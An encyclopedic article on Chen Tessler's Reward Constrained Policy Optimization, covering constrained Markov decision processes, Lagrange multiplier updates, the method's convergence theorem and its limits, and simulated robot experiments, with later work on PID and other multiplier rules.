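# Chen Tessler and Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

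## Chen Tessler and the problem of constraining a learning agent

Chen Tessler is a reinforcement learning researcher at the chip company NVIDIA. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Tessler is the lead author of Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), a method that trains a program to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a measured quantity, such as the torque in a robot's motors, under a limit.

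Tessler's profile on NVIDIA's research site, *Chen Tessler*, lists a B.Sc. and a Ph.D. from the Technion in Haifa and describes the doctoral research as a study of how theory and practice connect in reinforcement learning. Shie Mannor, a professor of electrical engineering, supervised the research. The Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* lists the doctoral thesis as *Structure and Priors in Reinforcement Learning* and dates the doctorate to 2022.

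Tessler, Givony and colleagues (2016) studied reusable skills in *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*, an early paper from Mannor's group that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2017. They trained separate networks on sub-tasks of the video game. A controller then chose between single actions and these learned skills. If it picked a skill, that skill's network ran until it finished, and then the controller chose again. The researchers also compressed several skills into one network so that the system could hold more of them. In the parts of Minecraft they tested, the system learned from less experience than a standard deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, and performed better. Daniel Mankowitz, a co-author, later wrote the RCPO paper with Tessler and Mannor.

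Tessler's NVIDIA publications begin in 2022. The company's pages list him at its Tel Aviv research lab, under Gal Chechik, and its page *Chen Tessler* says he now works on animating and controlling physically simulated characters. He was still at NVIDIA in mid-2026, when *GPC* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) listed him as a co-author, though with the company's Santa Clara address.

### How an agent learns from reward

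At each step $t$ of reinforcement learning, the agent (the learning program) observes the state $s_t$ of its surroundings and chooses an action $a_t$. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_t$. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose actions, and it assigns a probability to every available action in every state. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward.

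"Total" usually means a discounted total. Rewards further in the future count for less:

$$J_R^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible random outcomes, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. At the common value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together form a Markov decision process.

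Many current algorithms train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy itself. The critic predicts how much discounted reward will follow from a given state, a quantity called the value, $V$. The critic can learn this without waiting for an episode to end, because values at neighbouring steps obey a simple relation, the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

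The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. After a few steps, the algorithm can therefore compare the critic's prediction with the reward received plus a new prediction, and use the difference to correct the critic. The actor's update uses the same comparison to make actions that turned out better than predicted more likely. The alternative, Monte Carlo sampling, plays out whole episodes and scores them at the end, which needs more data and gives noisier estimates.

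A learning agent optimises the reward that somebody wrote down, which may not be what that person wanted. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) start from this problem in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. They write that an agent that maximises reward "often learns to exploit loopholes and misspecifications in the reward signal", which results in unwanted behaviour.

Tessler returned to mismatched objectives around 2020 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, a post on the Technion lab's blog. Tessler argues that the field trains agents to maximize the discounted total reward, usually over an unlimited future, but grades them on the undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps. The two objectives can call for different behaviour. For example, a basketball player with one second left should throw from anywhere on the court, but the same throw in the first minute would be foolish.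 Most deep reinforcement learning ignores the time remaining. Tessler also treats the discount factor as something to tune for each task, since 0.99 suited a simulated one-legged hopper, but a simulated swimmer needed a longer planning horizon.

Some of the criticism applies to Tessler's own papers, including RCPO. Tessler had tuned the settings for those papers on a single task, reused them unchanged on the others, and been "very proud" of it. According to the post, this practice hides the properties of each task. The post is still optimistic, and its main claim is that deep reinforcement learning had become reliable enough for researchers to return to fundamentals. Tessler's known public record is technical, including the 25 or more papers from 2017 to 2025 listed in the online bibliography *Chen Tessler*.

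### Why hand-chosen penalties are troublesome

The usual remedy for unwanted behaviour is to subtract something from the reward. Tessler and colleagues illustrate it with a standard test, a simulated humanoid that has to walk forward as far as possible without falling. Forward speed alone makes a poor reward, so the designers of the task added a bonus for staying up, a penalty for energy use and a penalty for hard impacts between feet and floor. Schematically:

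$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{speed} + w_2 \cdot \text{upright} - w_3 \cdot \text{energy} - w_4 \cdot \text{impact}$$

The designer has to pick the four weights, and each choice defines a different problem with a different best policy. Raising $w_3$ a little may make the humanoid walk with less motor effort, but if it is raised too far, the best policy may be to stand still and collect the bonus for staying up. Even a designer who knows the exact requirement, such as that the motors run at no more than a quarter of their strength on average, can't calculate the right $w_3$ from it. The designer has to train the agent, measure the result, change the weight and train again.

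A penalty weight that works on one robot also does not carry over to the next. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots with fixed penalties on torque, the turning force of the motors, and wanted average torque below 25%. A weight of 0.1 brought a running robot called the half-cheetah down to about 14%, but its reward fell from roughly 2,990 to just under zero, so it had in effect stopped running. On the humanoid, the same weight left torque at 28.5%, which was above the limit and almost the same as with no penalty. With a weight of 100, the humanoid's torque rose to 30.5% and it lost most of its reward.

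The paper attributes this to the scale of the rewards. A penalty has to be large to affect an agent that can earn a lot, and the same penalty swamps the rewards of an agent that earns little. Scale is surely part of the explanation, since multiplying every reward by ten means multiplying the weight by ten to keep the balance. But it doesn't explain the results for these two robots. Without a penalty, the half-cheetah earned nearly five times as much as the humanoid, yet the weight of 0.1 crippled the half-cheetah. How hard it is for a robot to move with less torque presumably matters too, and no designer knows that before training.

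An untrained agent also earns little reward, so a penalty that would be reasonable at the end of training can outweigh the reward at the start. The agent then learns to avoid the penalty by doing very little, and may never learn to do more.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) had already encountered this sensitivity in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They rewarded a simulated four-legged "ant" for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant incurred enormous costs in pursuit of reward, while with a weight of 5 it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

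### Limits in place of weights

A constraint lets the designer state the requirement directly. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds to the ordinary problem a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step, a rule $C$ for combining the costs of an episode into one number, and a threshold $\alpha$. With $J_C^{\pi}$ for the expected value of $C$ under policy $\pi$, the problem becomes:

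$$\max_{\pi} J_R^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C^{\pi} \leq \alpha$$

A policy that meets the condition is feasible, and the aim is to find the feasible policy with the most reward. The threshold is in the units of the quantity it limits. An engineer can therefore judge a limit of 25% torque without knowing how the reward is scaled, but can hardly do the same for a weight of 0.1.

Much depends on how $C$ combines the costs. The form closest to ordinary reinforcement learning is a discounted sum:

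$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] \leq \alpha$$

This has the same shape as the discounted reward and obeys the same Bellman equation, so a critic can learn it. It is often a strange thing to want, however. At $\gamma = 0.99$, torque at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of the same torque at step 0, and motors wear out no more slowly late in a run. For wear, the natural limit is on the average per step:

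$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{T-1}}{T}\right] \leq \alpha$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode. In other cases the designer cares about a single event. Tessler and colleagues use a grid on which a Mars rover must reach a goal, and the shorter routes pass closer to rocks. A crash ends the episode, and the limit applies to its probability:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\text{failure}) \leq \alpha$$

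At $\alpha = 0.5$ the rover can take a short, risky route, while $\alpha = 0.01$ forces it to take a safer one. Average and probability limits are not generally guaranteed to obey the Bellman equation in the form a critic needs, and much of RCPO's design addresses this problem.

All these forms limit an expectation, so a feasible policy can still exceed the limit in a particular episode. A rover that meets $\alpha = 0.01$, for example, may crash once in a hundred trips. A constraint also covers only a cost that somebody thought to measure. A limit on torque will keep a robot from overworking its motors, but it does nothing about a loophole in the reward that has no cost attached to it. The RCPO paper's claim that constraints may solve the problem of misspecified rewards therefore holds only for the part of the problem that designers can foresee.

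### What existed in 2018

The theory was well established by then, and Eitan Altman had set it out in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. When a problem has a modest number of states and known transition probabilities, linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, directly finds the best policy that satisfies the constraints. These conditions don't hold for a walking robot, because its states are continuous and the learning algorithm has no information about the physics beyond the samples it collects.

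For such cases researchers had turned to Lagrangian methods, which keep the penalty but stop treating its weight as fixed. The weight, now called a multiplier and written $\lambda$, changes during training according to how far the current policy is from the limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C^{\pi_k} - \alpha)\right)$$

with $\eta$ as a small step size. While the cost is above the threshold the multiplier climbs and the penalty bites harder. Once the cost drops below, the multiplier falls back, though never past zero. Vivek Borkar published an actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs along Lagrangian lines in 2005, and Shalabh Bhatnagar and K. Lakshmanan followed in 2012 with one that used function approximation, meaning that it estimated values with a parametrised formula in place of a table of states.

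The weakness of the approach is that the multiplier lags behind the policy. At best, only the final policy satisfies the constraint, and earlier ones may exceed the limit by a wide margin. Achiam and colleagues saw this with their ant, which stayed roughly within its limit under a Lagrangian method until about the 350th round of training. It then learned to run, and its constraint costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier, 1,000, kept simpler agents within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward.

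Their own method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), was meant for settings where violations during training matter, such as a factory robot arm learning next to people. At each update, CPO considers only policies whose action probabilities differ little, on average, from the current policy's. Among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If no estimate is within the limit, the update ignores reward and only reduces the cost.

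The multiplier still appears in the calculation, but CPO computes it from scratch at every update, so it doesn't lag. Achiam and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the policy can exceed the limit after one exact update. The bound is loose because it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. It also assumes the exact update, which the working algorithm only approximates. Their experiments provide better evidence. On the simulated tasks, CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected.

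However, CPO requires the cost to be a discounted sum. It doesn't cover a cap on average torque or on the chance of a crash, which were the limits Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor wanted to impose.

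## How RCPO works and what its proof establishes

RCPO is a Lagrangian method built for actor-critic learning. It turns the constrained problem into a search over the policy $\pi$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ together:

$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \left[J_R^{\pi} - \lambda\,(J_C^{\pi} - \alpha)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Lagrangian. For a given $\lambda$, the inner step finds the policy with the most reward after the penalty. The outer step minimises over $\lambda$, which raises the penalty while the cost is above the threshold $\alpha$ and lowers it once the cost is below. When the limit reduces the reward the agent can get, the search normally settles where the cost equals $\alpha$.

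### Three loops at different speeds

The critic learns fastest. It predicts the discounted total of a penalised reward, $r - \lambda c$, which subtracts each step's weighted cost from its reward. The actor changes more slowly, shifting towards actions for which the critic predicts a higher total. The multiplier $\lambda$ changes slowest. The usual Lagrangian update changes it by $\eta\,(J_C^{\pi} - \alpha)$ but never lets it fall below zero, and the algorithm measures the true cost $J_C^{\pi}$ on whole episodes.

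Because the loops run at different speeds, each can treat the slower ones as fixed. The actor, for instance, in effect solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an unchanging reward. This also makes RCPO easy to add to existing software. Tessler and colleagues combined it with two standard actor-critic algorithms, A2C for the Mars rover and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for the walking robots.

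The critic needs a quantity it can build up one step at a time, which an average doesn't allow. One step at torque 0.3 adds 0.03 to the average of a ten-step run but only 0.003 to the average of a 100-step run, and the length of a run isn't known in advance if the robot may fall over. The probability of a crash does obey a step-by-step equation, but that equation has no discount, so the probability can't share a critic with a discounted reward. Discounting also helps the critic learn, because each pass through the discounted Bellman equation shrinks the critic's errors by the factor $\gamma$, and this shrinkage disappears at $\gamma = 1$.

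RCPO avoids the problem by using two measures of cost. The actor and critic use a guiding penalty, $V_{C_\gamma}$, which is the discounted sum of the step costs. The critic therefore learns $V_R - \lambda V_{C_\gamma}$, which obeys the Bellman equation. RCPO still adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the guiding penalty, according to the true constraint, whether that is an average, a probability or something else.

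### A motor with one setting

Suppose a robot makes a single decision, choosing its one motor's torque $u$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is $2u - u^2$, which is highest at full torque. Its cost is $u$, with a limit of 0.25. Because there is only one step, the guiding penalty and the true constraint are the same, so the example isolates the multiplier's effect.

The penalised reward is $2u - u^2 - \lambda u$, and the torque that maximises it is $1 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and moves with a step size of 0.5, and the policy always finds the best torque for the current $\lambda$, training goes as follows:

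| Updates of $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | Torque |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.416 | 0.29 |
| in the limit | 1.5 | 0.25 |

RCPO finds the right weight, 1.5, without anyone guessing it. But every policy it produces before it reaches that weight breaks the limit, so it suits a simulator much better than a physical robot. Earlier Lagrangian methods have the same weakness.

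If the reward doubles to $4u - 2u^2$, the best torque becomes $1 - \lambda/4$ and the right penalty weight becomes 3. A designer who had fixed the weight at 1.5 would now get a torque of 0.625, well over the limit, while RCPO would keep raising $\lambda$ until it reached 3. This is what Tessler and colleagues mean by calling the algorithm "reward agnostic".

The claim holds for the final result but not for how quickly training reaches it. With the step size still at 0.5, ten updates bring the torque down only to 0.45 under the doubled reward, compared with 0.29 under the original reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw the same effect when they multiplied and divided a simulated robot's rewards by ten. The learning curves differed greatly, but became nearly identical once the researchers rescaled the cost's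 share of each policy update to match the reward's. Without such a correction, a designer who uses RCPO no longer has to tune the penalty but still has to tune how fast it changes.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main result in the RCPO paper, Theorem 2, says that under certain assumptions the algorithm converges, with probability one, to a fixed point whose policy is feasible. The first group of assumptions concerns the step sizes $\eta(k)$ at update $k$. For the multiplier and the actor they must satisfy

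$$\sum_k \eta(k) = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \eta(k)^2 < \infty, \qquad \frac{\eta_{\lambda}(k)}{\eta_{\pi}(k)} \to 0$$

Each loop's step sizes must sum to infinity, so that its parameters can move any distance, yet shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. The multiplier's step size must also shrink toward zero relative to the actor's, and the proof assumes a similar relationship between the actor's and the critic's. Step sizes of $1/k$ for the multiplier, $1/k^{0.75}$ for the actor and $1/k^{0.6}$ for the critic would meet these conditions.

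The theorem also requires a multiplier with no upper bound. If $\lambda$ could not exceed 1 in the motor example, the torque would stay at 0.5 forever. Finally, every local minimum of the guiding penalty must be a feasible policy. A policy is a local minimum if no small change to it lowers the guiding penalty.

The proof analyzes the loops from fastest to slowest. The critic converges because the policy and the multiplier are almost fixed on its timescale. The actor then converges for the current $\lambda$, which changes most slowly. If the policy remains infeasible, $\lambda$ keeps growing until the penalty outweighs the reward. The actor then effectively minimizes only the guiding penalty, so it converges to a local minimum of that penalty, which is feasible by assumption.

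The theorem rules out ending with a policy that violates the constraint, but the final policy could still earn almost no reward. Tessler and colleagues illustrate the last assumption with a robot that applies no torque and so doesn't move. This policy satisfies any torque limit and minimises both the guiding penalty and the true cost, so the guarantee holds if gradient descent can reach it from every starting point.

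The algorithm they ran also departs from the theorem's conditions. For the walking robots, they set the learning rate at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the actor, $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ for the critic and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the multiplier. The multiplier's rate was 600 times lower than the actor's, in line with the theory, but the critic's was half the actor's, and the theory requires it to be higher. They shrank the multiplier's rate by one part in a billion at a time to avoid oscillation, which amounts to at most 0.1% over a run of a million steps. Such departures are common in deep reinforcement learning, but they mean that the case for the working algorithm rests more on experiments than on the proof.

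### When the guiding penalty misleads

The assumption about local minima can fail in ordinary cases because discounting gives less weight to late costs. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to do a job, its average cost must be at most 0.25, and it has only two possible plans. Plan A costs 0.3 per step for the first 10 steps and nothing afterwards. Plan B costs nothing for the first 50 steps and 0.8 per step for the last 50.

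| | Average cost | Guiding penalty, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Guiding penalty, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.03 | 1.95 | 2.9 |
| Plan B | 0.40 | 0.04 | 19.1 |

Plan A is feasible and plan B isn't, but at a discount factor of 0.9 the guiding penalty is almost fifty times larger for A. An actor that follows this penalty will choose B unless A earns considerably more reward. The algorithm then measures B's true average, which is above the limit, and raises $\lambda$. This puts more weight on the guiding penalty and widens B's advantage. The multiplier can grow without bound while the policy stays infeasible.

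Tessler and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, at which the guiding penalty ranks the two plans correctly. But if the episode and both plans are ten times as long, the penalties become 19.0 for A and 0.5 for B, and the ranking is wrong again. The guiding penalty is therefore most reliable when costs are spread fairly evenly over an episode, or when the episode is short compared with the horizon that the discount factor implies. Motor torque in a steady run probably meets the first condition, but a cost that arrives mainly at the end of a task doesn't.

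Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the RCPO paper's appendix. If the guiding penalty has infeasible minima, following its gradient can't be relied on to satisfy the constraint, so they suggest estimating the gradient of the true constraint by Monte Carlo sampling. That would rank A and B correctly, but it no longer uses a critic for the constraint, so it loses RCPO's main advantages of lower noise and smaller data needs. If the true constraint itself has infeasible local minima, the algorithm may stop at one of them. The constraint then acts only as a regulariser, which discourages high cost without ensuring that it stays under the limit.

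### Feasible and best

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) addressed the separate question of whether a Lagrangian method could find the *best* feasible policy, and their result in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* was encouraging. For each $\lambda$, the highest achievable value of the Lagrangian is at least as large as the reward of the best feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these upper bounds and that reward. In the motor example, the bound is 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, and it reaches its minimum of 0.4375 at $\lambda = 1.5$. The best feasible torque, 0.25, also earns 0.4375, so the duality gap is zero.

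That is expected for a problem with such a simple curve, but reinforcement learning problems are generally not convex, and non-convex problems can have a gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that there is no gap if rewards are bounded, all constraints apply to discounted sums and some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. Their proof describes a policy by the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Any weighted average of two policies' shares is also achieved by some policy, and reward and cost are both linear in the shares, so the problem becomes a linear programme.

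For policies with a limited number of parameters, they proved that the loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the parametrised policies can imitate an arbitrary one. They concluded that algorithms of RCPO's type reach the optimum under mild assumptions. One of those assumptions is that the learner comes close to the best policy for every $\lambda$, which nobody can check for a walking robot. They also conceded that most networks in use can't imitate every policy, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. RCPO's robot controllers were networks of this kind. The theorem also doesn't cover an average torque limit combined with a discounted reward.

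Uncertainty about the environment can create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small counterexample in which the gap is positive when the transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range, and zero when that range narrows to a single value.

Even with a zero gap, the right multiplier may not lead to the right policy. The same four researchers showed this in a second paper, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). In their example, an agent moves between a central room and two side rooms. From the centre it must enter one of the side rooms, and from a side room it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and as much of the remaining time as possible in the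 centre. Choosing every move by a coin toss solves the problem, with the agent spending a third of its time in each room.

No weighted reward makes this policy the only optimal one. Suppose each step in the centre earns 1 and each step in a side room earns that room's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best by returning to the centre at every opportunity, and spends half its time there. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent does best by staying in that room forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

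A single limit can cause the same problem. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, another has a reward and cost of 0, and the average cost may be at most 0.25. The best policy within the limit takes the costly action a quarter of the time. But maximizing the penalized reward means always taking that action if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never taking it if $\lambda$ is above 1. The motor example avoids this problem only because its reward curve bends, which gives each $\lambda$ exactly one best torque.

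The standard theory behind RCPO's convergence theorem requires the policy the actor settles on to change continuously with $\lambda$, but in these examples it jumps from one extreme to the other. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that a Lagrangian method's policy kept switching on the room problem. The time spent in each room was right on average over the whole run, but the policy at any given moment was wrong, so stopping training and keeping the latest network would not give a solution.

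Their remedy is to make the multipliers an input to the policy. They train one network to act well for many values of $\lambda$, then keep updating $\lambda$ while the agent is in use. Each multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement, and the agent changes its behaviour when the shortfall grows large. They proved that the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to $\lambda$'s step size. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met all four requirements.

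The drawback is that the agent must keep measuring its costs after training, and may break a limit for a while before making up for it. One could also store all the policies from training and pick among them at random, but this is impractical for large networks. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) continues work on the first approach. It adds a running record of the constraint to the state and uses a bounded adjustment to the reward, where an earlier method imposed an infinite penalty once the agent had used up its allowance.

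### Lag and oscillation

In the motor example, the policy found the best torque immediately after each change in $\lambda$, but a neural network takes many updates to do so. Suppose the motor's policy takes small gradient steps, $u \leftarrow u + 0.1\,(2 - 2u - \lambda)$, while $\lambda$ keeps its step size of 0.5. Torque falls slowly while $\lambda$ keeps rising, reaching about 2.3 after ten updates, far above the correct 1.5. By the fifteenth update the torque is down to 0.02, and the motor has practically stopped. Then $\lambda$ falls, the torque climbs back above the limit, and the cycle repeats with smaller swings.

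In this example, oscillation appears whenever the multiplier's step size exceeds the policy's. Slowing the multiplier, as the convergence proof requires, prevents it. But a slow multiplier leaves the policy above the limit for longer, as Stooke and colleagues pointed out.

They traced the problem to the form of the update. The usual rule makes $\lambda$ a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Such a total keeps growing for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has already come back down, a quarter of a cycle late. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule found in many industrial controllers:

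$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total of past excesses, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Each constant $K$ sets the strength of its term. The first term responds immediately to a violation, and the last responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. In the slow motor example, adding only the first term with $K_P = 2.5$ eliminates the oscillation, and the torque falls through 0.81, 0.67 and 0.57, as it did when the policy responded instantly.

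Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The usual update made the cost oscillate or overshoot in most of these tasks, and the proportional term damped most of the swings. Speeding up the usual update also removed the swings but lowered the reward, because the multiplier then jumped between extremes from one update to the next.

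The PID rule has three constants to tune, and good values for one task may not suit another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, proposed a successor that borrows active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from engineering. It continually estimates how much noise and changes in the policy are disturbing the cost, and corrects $\lambda$ for them. It also starts with a target near the current cost and gradually lowers that target to the real limit. The usual rule and the PID rule are both special cases of this method. With PPO on a task in which a simulated car pushes an object, training broke the limit 68% of the time under the usual rule, 62% under PID and 42% under ADRC. On a racing-car task with a different learning algorithm, DDPG, the figures were close, at 71%, 72% and 68%. Better control of the multiplier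 reduces violations in training but is far from eliminating them, since even the best combination in these comparisons broke the limit 29% of the time.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, kept the slow multiplier and added a second, immediate penalty that applies only while the policy is over the limit. This penalty is smaller when the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy, to avoid overshooting. Because it vanishes once the policy is within the limit, it doesn't change the solution of the original problem. On four navigation tasks, the method earned more reward than any competing method that kept within the limit. It needs good estimates of how the cost responds to the policy, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that these become noisy when costs are rare or abrupt, as they are for a rover that seldom crashes.

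## What experiments and later use show about RCPO

Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO in simulation. They used a Mars rover on a grid to test the guiding penalty, and six robots that walk, hop or swim to test the adjustable multiplier.

### The rover and the guiding penalty

The rover loses 0.01 in reward for each step, which favours the shorter, rockier routes. On 5% of moves it goes in a random direction, so any route near rocks is risky.

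Tessler and colleagues limited the probability of a crash to 1% in one scenario and 50% in the other. The comparison method also adjusted $\lambda$, but it had no guiding penalty and estimated the effect of the constraint from whole episodes. In both scenarios RCPO learned faster and its results varied less. This supports the argument for having the critic learn a discounted cost.

But the rover is an easy test of that idea. At a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 30 steps into a trip still counts for 74% of its full weight, so on trips of a few dozen steps, the guiding penalty should rank routes in much the same order as their crash probabilities would. The multiplier also started at 0.6 to shorten training, so a hand-chosen weight played some part. The 1% limit is also hard to check precisely, because the researchers measured safety over 1,024 trips at a time. A rover with a true crash rate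 of 1% will crash about ten times in that many trips, give or take three.

### Six robots with a torque limit

For the robots, the limit was 25% average torque, and each trained for a million steps. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table shows RCPO's final results beside those of the fixed weight that earned the most reward while staying within the limit.

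| Robot | RCPO: torque | RCPO: reward | Best fixed weight within the limit | Its torque | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 72.7 | 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 0 | 24.6% | 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26% | 1,138.5 | 0.1 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | none | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,031.5 | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1,012.2 |

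RCPO finished above the limit on three of the six robots. The researchers call its solutions "feasible (or near feasible)", but they also count results as valid only at or below the limit, and by that standard half of the runs failed. The largest excess was 1.7 percentage points, which an engineer could probably offset by setting a slightly lower limit.

The humanoid results are the strongest evidence for RCPO. No fixed penalty weight brought the humanoid's torque under the 25% limit, but RCPO did, and it earned almost as much reward as training without a penalty (606 against 617). On the half-cheetah, RCPO went slightly over the limit but kept the robot running, whereas a fixed weight of 0.1 effectively stopped it.

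RCPO's worst result was on Walker2d, where training with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward, so the right multiplier at the end of training was zero. Perhaps the torque was too high early on, and the rising penalty pushed the robot into a weak gait that it never left. The ant may have had a similar problem, since it finished almost ten points below the limit even though it could earn more by using more torque.

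The choice of fixed weights also favors RCPO. The experiment included no weight between 0.00001 and 0.1, and across that gap the half-cheetah's torque fell from 41% to 14%. A weight that gives about 25% presumably lies in between. RCPO's multiplier probably ended up in that range too. It started at zero with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so even if it had been updated at each of the million steps, with torque always 13 points over the limit, it would have reached only about 0.06. A designer who had tried 0.001 and 0.01 might have matched RCPO's result. The experiment shows that RCPO can spare a designer that search, but not that it performs better than a well-chosen fixed penalty.

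The published figures include no measure of spread, so small differences in the table, such as RCPO's 2% lead on the ant, deserve little weight. On the humanoid, a penalty weight of 0.1 left torque unchanged but nearly doubled the reward, to 1,152. A penalty can't raise the highest reward a robot could earn, so this much larger difference must come from chance or from some effect on how the robot explored.

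Tessler and colleagues did not compare RCPO with CPO, the main rival at the time, because CPO handles only discounted sums. That is a fair reason to leave CPO out of these tests, but RCPO can also handle discounted sums, so they could have compared the two on a problem that suits both. They instead suggested combining the methods, using CPO to control the guiding penalty during training.

### A reproduction on one robot

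*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 reproduction in ICLR Blogposts, covers only the half-cheetah. The bloggers added RCPO to the PPO code in Stable-Baselines3, a public library, and kept almost all the original settings. After a million steps, their robot ran forward within the torque limit, and they considered their results comparable to the original. In their videos, the robots with little or no penalty moved their legs faster and tumbled, while those with fixed penalty weights of 10 and 100 applied no torque.

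The penalty weights did not have the same effect in the reproduction, though. A weight of 0.1 was enough to stop the half-cheetah in the original experiment, but in the reproduction it still ran at a weight of 1.0, with 39% torque and a reward of about 1,500. The multiplier therefore had to grow much larger, and the bloggers gave it a higher learning rate than the policy. They also used the same learning rate for the actor and the critic. Both choices violate the convergence theorem's conditions on step sizes.

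The bloggers suspect that PPO caused the difference, because it clips each policy update and so weakens the penalty's effect. But Tessler and colleagues also used PPO, so clipping alone is a poor explanation. The two programs may have scaled their rewards differently. Whatever the cause, the reproduction suggests that RCPO can work outside the conditions of its proof, and that its learning rates need retuning even for the same robot and algorithm. One line of the printed code appears to subtract the multiplier instead of the threshold, but the code that produced the results may differ from the code printed in the blog post.

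### How the multiplier rule performs in benchmarks

Most larger tests cover methods closely related to RCPO. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019 and tested Lagrangian versions of PPO and of TRPO, an older algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In their study of the Lagrange multiplier, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues recount that these simple methods were competitive with more elaborate ones.

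That study fills the gap left by the RCPO paper's choice of fixed weights. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO on eight tasks with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, running each weight ten times, to approximate the best reward achievable at each level of cost. They then set two cost limits per task and compared three ways to meet them: the best fixed weight, the plain multiplier update that RCPO uses, and the PID rule.

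No method was consistently best, but the plain update did better than its reputation suggests. By the published averages, it stayed within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, compared with nine each for PID and the fixed weights, and it never exceeded the limit by more than 11%. With a simulated ant and a tight limit on speed violations, the fixed weight averaged a reward of about −2,600, with enormous variation between runs. The plain update averaged about 3,400 but slightly exceeded the limit.

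Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of the PID rule, with its derivative term switched off. They also used the cost rescaling from Stooke and colleagues, which the original RCPO lacks. In many cases the spread is large enough that some runs probably broke the limit even where the average stayed within it.

The curves also show why testing a method at a single limit is a weak test. In a task where a robot circles inside a safe zone, tightening the limit below a cost of about 20 loses a lot of reward, while loosening it above 20 gains little. A method can therefore look good at one limit and poor at another. Tessler and colleagues tested their robots at only one limit, 25% torque.

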